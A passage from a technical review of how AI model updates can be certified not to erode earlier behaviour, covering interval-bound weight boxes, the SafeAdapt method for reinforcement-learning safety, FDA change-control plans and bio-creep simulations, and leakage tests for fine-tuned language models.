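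Updating a single layer also makes the mathematics much easier. The embedding of each text is fixed and each class has its own weights, so interval bound propagation gives the exact range of scores for each example. In deeper networks, the computed ranges quickly become wider than the true ones.

### Why interval bounds loosen with depth

The method records a range for each neuron but not how the neurons depend on one another, which is also why subtracting two versions' output ranges is so imprecise. The error grows with depth because the method computes each layer's ranges from the previous layer's.

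Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, study layers that randomly rotate n-dimensional space. Each layer widens the interval bounds by a factor of about √(2n/π), which is about 8 when n is 100. At that size, three layers widen the bounds by a factor of about 500, but the true ranges by a factor of only about 8.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in untrained linear networks, where the precision of the bounds falls exponentially with depth. They also found that training a network with interval bounds makes the bounds much tighter but reduces the network's accuracy. Both papers study ranges of inputs, but the same problem arises with ranges of weights, because after the first layer the method is again working with ranges of neuron values.

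A change to an early weight passes through every later layer, so it loosens the final bounds the most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the search to give early layers very little room in a deep network, perhaps so little that they are effectively frozen. The method can in principle handle a model of any size, but the certified box for a large model may be too small for any useful update. Zonotopes, which VeryDiff uses to track how neurons depend on one another, would reduce the problem. The framework allows them, though the published calculations use boxes.

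### When the language model itself changes

Methods for updating a language model's own weights offer weaker assurances. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that resembles projection onto a certified box. It records a layer's inputs while the model refuses a set of harmful prompts, then restricts fine-tuning to directions in which changing the layer's weights has almost no effect on its output for those inputs. This should keep the layer's response to the recorded prompts nearly the same, but there is no proven limit on how much its response to other prompts can change.

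Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, try to predict which facts a model will forget during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they make small changes to the weights and measure how these affect the gap in score between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They use these measurements to compute an upper limit on the probability that the model will forget each fact.

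The researchers tested 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A simplified limit, which ignores changes in the measured effects during training, failed in 14 of them. The complete limit held in all 112, but it covers only facts for which those changes are smaller than the gap. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which the researchers had validated their measurements. This helps explain why accurate measurements near the starting point did not reliably predict forgetting. The method also requires the developer to know the training procedure and data in advance, while a certified box covers any update that stays inside it.

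If a customer fine-tunes a model, the original developer may also want evidence that the customer respected the limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to prove cryptographically that an update stayed within a declared size or form, without revealing the new weights. For GPT-2, a proof is 1.7 megabytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to check. The proof covers only how the parameters changed, so it doesn't by itself show that the model behaves safely.

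Combining such a proof with a certified box could close this gap. An update stays inside the box if its total length is at most the distance from the current model to the nearest side. In the two-weight example, any change of length up to 1/6 stays inside. For a deep network with nearly frozen layers, that distance could be close to zero.

### SafeAdapt: safe actions in every critical state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends certified boxes from accuracy on an old task, which is an average, to reinforcement learning requirements that apply to every situation. The aim is for a policy to learn a new task while remaining safe on the old one.

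In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions determine which states it reaches, so an updated policy may reach states that the old one never visited. Data from the old policy's episodes could miss these states. SafeAdapt avoids this problem by checking every state in which an unsafe action is possible, whether or not any policy is likely to reach it.

An engineer writes a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In the grid game Frozen Lake, for example, moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe. A program then uses the rule to list every state with an unsafe action, along with the safe actions there. The specification requires the policy's preferred action to be safe in every listed state.

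SafeAdapt needs a measure that changes smoothly to search for a box, so it uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions, a total above m/(m + 1) guarantees that the most probable action is safe. For example, if there are two safe actions and their total probability is above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

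Below the threshold, the most probable action can switch from safe to unsafe even when the total probability of the safe actions rises. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the most probable action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable.

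SafeAdapt applies the strictest threshold to every critical state and searches for a large box of policies that all meet it. Training on the new task then proceeds normally, except that the program clips every weight to its allowed range after each step. Every intermediate policy is therefore also safe on the old task.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, where the second task moves the holes, and on Poisoned Apple, where an agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones that change position. The table shows averages over ten runs on the smallest grids.

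| Game and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
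| Poisoned Apple, ordinary training | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, EWC kept a safe choice in 94 percent of critical states, but 40 percent of its episodes on the old task were unsafe. A mistake in one state can make many episodes unsafe if the agent usually passes through that state. In Poisoned Apple, ordinary training and EWC made some critical states unsafe, but the agents never reached them in the test episodes, so testing on episodes alone would have missed the problem.

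The comparison with EWC used a single penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, but still without a guarantee. On a larger Frozen Lake grid with 64 squares, SafeAdapt kept all of the old task's critical states safe, compared with 79 percent for EWC and 49 percent for ordinary training. However, SafeAdapt reached the new goal in only 88 percent of episodes, while the other two methods always reached it.

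### The new task and other gaps in the certificate

SafeAdapt's certificate does not cover the new task. In Frozen Lake, the proof uses only the positions of the old holes, so a policy could lead the agent into every new hole and still be certified. An agent learning by trial and error may well fall into some of them during training.

The Poisoned Apple results contain a likely example. Before the update, the policy was certified safe on the old task. On the new task, it collected all the good apples in every episode but earned an average reward of −0.04. Each good apple adds 1 to the reward and each poisoned apple subtracts 1, so the policy probably picked up a poisoned apple for each good one.

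To protect the new task as well, a developer would have to label its unsafe actions and find a policy inside the old box that avoids them. They could then certify a second box around that policy and keep the overlap between the two boxes. But the old box may not contain a safe policy for the new task. If the two tasks require opposite actions in the same state and the input doesn't identify the task, no policy can be safe on both. The Frozen Lake experiments avoid this conflict by including the task's identity in the input.

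The old task's certificate also depends on the labels being right. If the engineer overlooks a hazard, no policy in the box is guaranteed to avoid it. The certificate also holds only if the policy always takes its most probable action. A policy that sampled actions according to their probabilities could meet the two-action threshold in a state by giving safe actions a total probability of 0.7, and still act unsafely there 30 percent of the time.

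The certificate also does not preserve performance. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary training. The specification required the agent to avoid poisoned apples but not to collect good ones, so the reward could fall by about half without violating the specification.

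## Medical software: simulated approval policies and the FDA's change plans

A certified box covers every model inside it, so it sets a limit on how far performance can fall before anyone has trained the next version. Regulators of medical software rarely have such a proof. They judge a new version by its accuracy on patients, and they may require only that it not be much worse than an earlier version. That requirement can stay the same across a chain of versions while the performance it permits keeps falling.

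Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for diagnostic software. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist when it finds a likely one. In the manufacturer's evaluation, it flagged 87 percent of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and left 89 percent of the other scans unflagged (its specificity). The company might later retrain it on more images or add information from health records, and each new version could be better or worse on either measure.

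### Non-inferiority tests and bio-creep

A comparison of two versions on a few hundred patients could easily miss a real decline in performance, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one. In a non-inferiority test, the developer must show that the new version is not unacceptably worse. Before the test, the developer or regulator chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in performance they will tolerate. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

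For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the new version's measured sensitivity is 0.02 lower. If the standard error of that difference is 0.015, the true loss is at most 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.015, or about 0.045, with 95 percent confidence, so the version passes. With fewer patients, the standard error might be 0.03. The upper limit would then be about 0.069, and the version would fail even though the measured loss is the same.

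A tolerance of zero would be impractical. A new version exactly as good as the old one would pass the test only 5 percent of the time, however many patients the developer tested. A zero tolerance would also rule out useful trade-offs, such as losing one point of sensitivity to gain ten points of specificity.

But tolerated losses can add up. Suppose drug A cures 80 percent of patients and regulators tolerate a loss of 10 percentage points. Drug B cures 72 percent and passes a trial against A. Drug C cures 64 percent and passes against B, and drug D cures 56 percent and passes against C. Every trial result was correct, yet D's cure rate is 24 percentage points lower than A's. In drug development, this gradual decline is called bio-creep. Feng and colleagues take the term from a 2008 article on non-inferiority trials by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming. They expect the risk to be greater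 for software, because a company can change software much more quickly and easily than a drug.

### The approval policies

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update AI software under a procedure agreed in advance, without a separate review of each update. It did not specify the procedure. Feng and colleagues simulated several candidate procedures. At each time step in the simulations, a developer proposes a new version and data arrive from more patients. A fixed policy then determines which versions are approved.

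They call a new version acceptable relative to an earlier one if it is worse by no more than the tolerance on any measure and better on at least one. The simulations used sensitivity and specificity as the measures, with a tolerance of 0.05 on each.

| Policy | Updates that it approves |
|---|---|
| Fixed | None |
| Blind | All |
| Reset | Those that test as acceptable relative to the last approved version |
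| Baseline | Those that test as acceptable relative to the first version |
| BAC | Those that test as acceptable relative to every version approved so far, with a cap on expected bad approvals |
| BABR | The same as BAC, but the cap rises when new versions prove better |

Reset raises the standard whenever the software improves, which encourages further improvement. Baseline suits software that was already very accurate at the start. A manufacturer could also defend Baseline by arguing that the law only requires a device to do better than care without it.

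### Small exchanges that add up

The first simulation was designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposed version was 0.025 worse than the current one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. A developer might propose such versions without meaning any harm, for example by making the software cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to its training data.

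Two updates, one in each direction, change both measures by 0.0125 − 0.025 = −0.0125. Ten updates, five in each direction, therefore lower both measures by 0.0625, which is more than the loss permitted in any single test.

Under Reset, the software went through about nine updates on average in 200 time steps. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719, slightly more than this arithmetic predicts for nine updates. The decline didn't require any testing errors, because each version was acceptable relative to the one before. More data would not have prevented the decline and might have sped it up, since a larger sample makes it easier to confirm a gain of 0.0125 and to rule out a loss of more than 0.05.

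Baseline, BAC and BABR all stopped after about one update because the second proposal is 0.0125 worse than the first version on both measures. That proposal is acceptable compared with the version it would replace but not compared with the first, so any policy that still tests against the first version should reject it.

### When the software improves first

In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 time steps, then got worse for ten, better for ten, and so on up to step 100. This is probably more realistic, since few manufacturers would propose only bad updates.

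Baseline failed here because, by the time the proposals began to get worse, the software had improved so much that almost any proposal could beat the first version. Baseline let through about 42 updates and, according to Feng and colleagues, performed like Blind, with accuracy rising and falling along with the proposals. The table shows averages over 50 runs. "Bad approvals" is the highest average number, in any window of 15 time steps, of approved versions that were unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version.

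| Policy | Final sensitivity, small exchanges | Bad approvals | Final sensitivity, rise and fall | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 0.711 | 15.00 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |

Baseline allowed the manufacturer to replace a version with a sensitivity of about 0.80, which patients already had, with a worse one. The final version's sensitivity was still higher than the original's, 0.749 against 0.697, so someone who cares only about a minimum standard could reasonably call the result a success.

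Reset, the worst policy in the first simulation, did slightly better than all the others in this one. It compared each declining proposal with the last approved version, which was also the best so far. A regulator who had seen only one of the two simulations could easily have picked the wrong simple policy.

BAC and BABR did well in both because they test a proposal against every approved version. If the tests make no errors, neither sensitivity nor specificity can ever fall more than 0.05 below its highest value among the approved versions. The tolerance therefore limits the total loss over the chain instead of the loss at each step. A developer can still use the tolerance once, for example by permanently giving up 0.05 of sensitivity for a gain in specificity.

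### Spending and earning back an error budget

Repeated testing also makes wrong approvals more likely. A test at the 5 percent level wrongly approves an unacceptable version up to 5 percent of the time. If a developer submits 20 such versions and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Over 200 such versions, the developer could expect up to ten wrong approvals.

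BAC deals with this by giving the whole chain a shared budget. In the simulations, that budget capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test of a new version uses an amount equal to the chance of error that the test allows, and the developer gets that amount back once the test drops out of the window.

Spreading a budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 proposals leaves about 0.013 for each, compared with 0.05 under Reset. The test's confidence interval is about 35 percent wider at 0.013 than at 0.05, and the developer would need about 1.8 times as many patients to narrow it to the width at 0.05.

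A permanent budget would give a stronger guarantee, but it would never be replenished, so each test would have to be stricter than the last until hardly any update could pass. Statisticians call this problem alpha-death. A window lets approvals continue indefinitely, but bad approvals can accumulate. An allowance of 0.2 per 15 time steps adds up to more than two expected bad approvals over 200 steps.

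Comparing a proposal with many earlier versions doesn't use up the budget faster. BAC runs the comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable version is wrongly approved only if it passes every comparison, including the first one it ought to fail. The chance of passing that one is at most the level of the test, so each comparison can use the full level.

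Each proposal also stays under consideration for several time steps, and the policy retests it as data arrive. The simulations divide the permitted error among a planned number of these tests. Developers of language models use other tests that stay valid however often they check the data.

BABR lets the developer earn a larger allowance for bad approvals. When a version proves better than the previous benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark, and the allowance in that window grows by another 0.2. Feng and colleagues chose to reward new benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each slightly better than the other on a different measure.

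### What the protection costs

Stricter tests also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer kept retraining the same type of model on a growing dataset, so nearly every update helped. All the policies that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 0.95 or higher by the end, but at different speeds. Averaged over the 40 time steps, sensitivity was 0.922 under Blind, 0.840 under Reset and 0.825 under BAC and BABR. Most of the drop in average sensitivity therefore came from testing updates at all, and controlling the error rate added relatively little to it.

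In a fourth simulation, every proposal improved both measures by 4 percent. Average sensitivity was 0.790 under Blind, 0.771 under Reset, 0.757 under BABR and 0.753 under BAC. BABR's reward scheme was supposed to help most in this situation, but the table shows a gain of only 0.004 over BAC. (The text of the paper gives a difference of 4 percent between the final versions under BABR and Reset, while its table shows both ending at 0.802.)

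Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

### A stable population

BAC and BABR have been proven to keep errors within budget, but the proofs assume that the patient population and the source of the data stay the same, that the monitoring data represent those patients, and that someone can establish the correct diagnosis. Hospitals often break these assumptions when they buy new scanners, treat different patients or change how they record information. A diagnostic tool can also interfere with its own evaluation, because doctors who see its result may treat the patient differently, and no one then learns what would have happened otherwise.

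A final simulation tested BAC when accuracy rises and falls over time. The proposed versions were always worse than the current one on average. If they were also worse at every moment, BAC still worked, with 0.02 bad approvals. But BAC approved some proposals when they were temporarily better, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that never changed. The gap was smaller when averaged over the whole run, 0.687 against 0.712.

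The data used for approval described patients from the recent past, and the ranking of the versions had changed by the time the new version was in use. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also note that a bad approval is hard to define when an update that looks harmful one month may look excellent the next.

### Reusing the same test data

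The policies also test each proposal only on data that arrive after the developer has submitted it. This prevents developers from fitting a version to the test, but it means waiting for new patients every time. Feng and Romain Pirracchio, of the University of California, San Francisco, worked on this problem with FDA researchers in a project that began in December 2020. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* lists two aims for the project, approving updates that protect performance as medical practice changes and approving updates by reusing one central benchmark dataset, since collecting a new one for every minor change may not be practical. The project produced a 2022 paper on sequential modification with test data reuse.

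Reusing test data is risky because every result reveals something about the data. A developer could keep whatever changes happen to raise the score and end up with a version that does well only on the patients in the test set.

Limiting what the developer learns makes it possible to bound this risk. Suppose a developer submits ten versions in turn and learns only whether each one passed. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions depending on the first result, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 1,023. If the chance of wrongly approving each one is at most 0.05/1,023, the chance of any wrong approval is at most 5 percent. This requires a confidence interval about 2.4 times as wide as for a single test. If the developer also sees exact scores, the number of possible versions grows much faster, and so does the width of the interval.

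### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer generally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

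The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data, and the performance that each should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and sets the criteria that it must meet.
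- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA revised the guidance in August 2025. The revised version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same contents. It also covers labeling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

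The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that manufacturers don't have to use a plan. Departing from an authorized plan has legal consequences, though, because the device then generally counts as adulterated and misbranded. If a manufacturer cannot get a new version to meet the criteria, it has to record the failure and leave the old version in place.

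### Which earlier version counts

The FDA's December 2024 text recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, which combines the comparisons that distinguished Reset from Baseline. Comparison with the original would have stopped the slow decline in the first simulation, and comparison with the last version would have blocked most of the later losses in the second.

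A gap remains if the software first improves and then declines through small exchanges between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose both measures are 0.70 in the original and an approved update raises them to 0.80. The manufacturer then makes the exchanges from the first simulation, each of which lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125. After 14 exchanges, both measures have fallen to 0.7125. Each version is acceptable relative to the previous one and the original under Feng and colleagues' definition, yet nearly all of the improvement is gone. A policy that also compared each new version with the best earlier one would reject the second exchange.

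An appendix to the guidance nearly closes this gap. Its questions for manufacturers to consider include how they will evaluate performance relative to previously validated versions, including the original. A manufacturer who tested against all of those versions would follow the same rule as BAC. But the main text recommends only two comparisons, and the FDA sets no general tolerance. Each manufacturer proposes its own criteria for the agency to review.

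The hypothetical examples in the guidance show how much these criteria can differ. In one, a company retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity must stay within a set non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the margin were 3 points, all the updates together could lower sensitivity by at most 3 points, apart from statistical error. In another, a company wants to speed up software that finds possible cancers during imaging, but sensitivity and specificity must not fall below a fixed level.

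The imaging example has the same structure as the one-weight speed controller. The company improves one quantity, while others may fall until they reach a fixed limit. If faster detection reduces sensitivity, a series of successful updates could lower sensitivity all the way to its limit while every version complied with the plan.

### Cumulative change within a plan and between plans

The FDA's December 2024 text does address cumulative change. It recommends that the impact assessment compare the unmodified device with the device as modified by each change, explain how one change affects another, and describe the combined effect of all the changes. It also recommends that manufacturers plan to test the changes together, where applicable.

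This assessment takes place before the updates exist, however, and it covers the changes listed in the plan. "Retrain on new data" is one item on that list, but it could produce a new version every year. The combined effect of five different planned changes is not the same as the effect of making one of them five times. In its guidance, the FDA does ask manufacturers how often they expect to update, and it recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes. For repeated retraining, the main protection seems to be the comparison with the original device.

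That protection depends on which version counts as the original. Many devices reach the US market by the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. A decline in the predicate under its plan therefore doesn't lower the standard for the new device.

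The reference can still change later, because once the FDA has cleared the updated device in a new submission, that version can also serve as a predicate. The FDA does not intend to re-review whether the updates made under the old plan were adequate, but it does need to understand how the device performs now.

Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall 3 points below the original. A manufacturer uses the whole allowance, gets the updated device cleared and starts a new plan with the same allowance. If "original" now means the newly cleared version, sensitivity could fall 9 points over three plans. This is bio-creep at the level of whole plans instead of single updates. The rules allow this sequence, but a reviewer who noticed the lower sensitivity could refuse clearance.

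### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar exemption. A high-risk AI system, a category that includes many medical devices, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

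The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system in compliance with the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. "Consistent" suggests some comparison over time, but the exemption doesn't specify a reference version or a tolerance, or require an assessment of cumulative change. The FDA's recommendations are more specific on these points, although they aren't binding and the European rule is.

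A provider could therefore satisfy the exemption by checking every version against the same fixed requirements, as in the speed controller example. Versions could drift toward the minimum those requirements allow if the provider's documentation doesn't limit the planned changes precisely enough.

### How often manufacturers update their devices

So far, version chains in medical AI have been short. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified 416 separate AI devices in FDA approval documents up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, and only six of those updates reportedly involved retraining on new data. The median time between approvals was 17 months. The researchers estimated that about 20 percent of devices receive some kind of update within two years and about 35 percent within seven.

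Most updates added features that manufacturers could sell. In 55 devices, the manufacturer had added a new prediction task, such as extending software that found wrist fractures to ankles and elbows. Another 22 devices had changes to the model that the documents didn't explain, so the true number of retrained devices may be higher than six. The documents for only three of those six gave any indication of how much data the manufacturer had used.

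These figures mostly describe the period before change plans came into use. They also include only updates that led to a new submission, which plans are meant to avoid, so this method will miss more updates as plans become more common. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe updates in the device's labeling, which could become a better source.

Few devices have been retrained, so bio-creep has had little opportunity to occur in practice, and the evidence for it in medical software comes from simulations. But Wu and colleagues found that a single retraining can do more damage than many small steps. They trained each model to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three hospitals, then retrained it on 5,000 images from another. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher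 than one without it.

Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. Continual-learning methods try to prevent this kind of loss, called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers note that choices such as mixing in other data during retraining can affect the result.

The choice of test patients can therefore matter as much as the choice of reference version. When the researchers retrained a model from the National Institutes of Health on images from a Boston hospital, its AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston and fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the original site. The average AUC across the two sites rose from 0.740 to 0.787. The update would pass a non-inferiority test on that average, although the loss at the original site is almost three times the simulations' tolerance of 0.05.

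Wu and colleagues suggest letting manufacturers retrain and validate a separate version for each hospital. The FDA allows this in its guidance, which includes an example of ventilator software with different updates at different sites. Each hospital would have its own sequence of versions, and the manufacturer would need to compare each new version with the earlier ones on that hospital's patients.

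## Language-model updates: certifying where behaviour changed

The FDA's change plans and the European exemption both rely on a description the manufacturer writes before making a change. Neither provides a way to check afterwards that the update changed only what the manufacturer described. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, develop such a check for language models. They also trained 256 updated models to see which would pass, and found that ordinary training nearly always changes decisions well outside its target area.

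### Declared change envelopes and leakage

Suppose a company wants to make its general question-answering model better at medicine. Before training, the company specifies a region of inputs where it intends the update to change decisions, such as all medical questions. This region is the declared change envelope. The company can define it with a rule, a written description that a fixed judge model applies, or a score and a cut-off. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the definition later.

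After training, the company runs both versions on the same user questions. For a multiple-choice question, the decision is the option the model gives the highest probability. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the declared change envelope on which the two versions make different decisions. Measuring it doesn't require the correct answers, because it only compares the two versions. Unlike ε-equivalence, which limits the change on the worst input, leakage is a share of traffic and excludes the intended change.

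A developer who could choose the region after training could draw it around every changed decision and report no leakage. A region that covered all traffic would also have no leakage, so Usama and Qadir always report what share of traffic the region covers.

### Why a limit on total change fails

A simpler check would limit the share of all decisions that an update may change. But a useful update has to change some of them. If the declared region contains a share m of the traffic, then

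total change = m × (share changed inside) + (1 − m) × leakage

One update in the study taught a model to file science and technology news under business. News questions made up 8.9 percent of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7 percent of the decisions on them. Those changes alone amount to 2.1 percent of all decisions, so a 2 percent limit on overall change would have rejected the update even with no leakage. A 5 percent limit would have accepted it, but would also accept an update that changed nothing inside the region and 5.5 percent of the decisions outside it.

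A limit on total change suits updates that should leave every decision alone, such as quantization. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, presents DISCERN, a method for such updates. When two versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on less than 1 percent of unlabelled traffic, accuracy on that traffic has fallen by less than 1 percentage point, and nobody needs to label anything. If they disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements.

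In Balachandran's tests with a tolerance of 1 point, 56 percent of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When disagreement was too common for that, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. DISCERN also distinguished two kinds of compression that an engineer might consider equally safe. Storing a classifier's weights with 4 or 8 bits left its accuracy almost unchanged. Simplifying its weight matrix by halving the rank lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, and DISCERN raised an alarm.

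DISCERN measures the net effect on accuracy, so it cannot detect changes that cancel out. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a model on medical questions, its accuracy on all other subjects rose by 1.1 points. A test based on accuracy would have recorded a small improvement, although the update had changed 9.9 percent of the model's decisions on those subjects.

### A test that allows continuous checking

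To certify an update, the developer has to show from a sample that its leakage is below some tolerance. Most developers would like to check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is good enough. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't allow this, because it holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check is another chance to be misled by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2 percent. When they rechecked an ordinary 95 percent limit after every five samples, they wrongly certified 33 percent of the updates as below 2 percent.

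An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 5 percent, however often the developer looks at the results and whenever they stop. It works like a bet that the leakage is below 2 percent. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and draws inputs from outside the declared region. Each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent, and a changed decision reduces it to zero. If the true leakage is 2 percent, the stake stays level on average, and if the leakage is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can certify the update if it does.

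Reaching 20 takes 149 unchanged decisions in a row, which is close to the minimum for any valid test. But a single changed decision ends the bet, and real updates change a few. Usama and Qadir therefore split the stake among ten bets, nine of which lose only part of their money when a decision changes. This version needs 172 samples to reach 20 if no decision changes.

Their main test, a related one called a confidence sequence, gives an upper limit on the leakage after every sample, so the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance beforehand. When no leakage occurs, it needs 451 unlabelled samples to certify that leakage is at most 2 percent. The number of samples needed rises steeply as the true leakage approaches the tolerance. In simulations, the median was 2,340 samples when the leakage was 1 percent and 10,350 when it was 1.5 percent.

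Numerical noise limits how small a tolerance anyone can certify. A computer processes questions in batches, and changing the batch size slightly changes the rounding. In the two main models, this alone altered 0.7 and 0.9 percent of decisions, nearly all of them close calls. Certifying a tolerance much below 1 percent is therefore impossible unless the developer removes this noise.

### How far ordinary updates leak

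The study used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Usama and Qadir set aside 30 percent of the questions for training and measured leakage on the rest. They kept half of those audit questions unused until the end to check whether the results held.

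The medical update was trained on 2,000 exam questions, the legal update on 2,000 questions about court decisions, and the policy update on 2,000 news articles with the new filing rule. The table shows results for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The last column shows results for LoRA with anchoring, a change to the training objective that the next section explains.

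| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the region | Leakage | Share of all changes that fell inside | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

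Across all the training runs, only 7 to 36 percent of the decisions that these updates changed were inside the declared region. For the medical and legal updates, average accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 points, even though 7 to 13 percent of decisions there switched between right and wrong. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers showed the same pattern. One that adapted Llama to Russian changed 14.1 percent of its decisions on the English questions, but its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

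The policy update leaked the most because the model had learned a rule about option letters instead of subjects. In the training data, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" always option D. More than 80 percent of the changed decisions outside the news region moved to option C, whatever the subject. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 11.4 percent on Llama, but the remaining leakage was still about ten times the numerical noise.

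Another update taught the models 400 deliberately false facts, so every answer marked correct in training differed from the one the original model would have given. Qwen learned to avoid its original answers, and its accuracy on questions outside the region fell to 7.6 percent, well below the 28.6 percent expected from guessing.

Declaring a better region would not solve the problem. A judge model that read the description of an update's purpose did about as well as chance at predicting which decisions outside the declared region would change. A low-compute trial run of the same training usually predicted them well, but to keep leakage to 5 percent, the developer would have had to declare 19 to 40 percent of all traffic.

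### Anchoring to the old model's decisions

Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities on questions outside the region. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Across the 256 trained models, the rank correlation between leakage and this divergence was 0.94.

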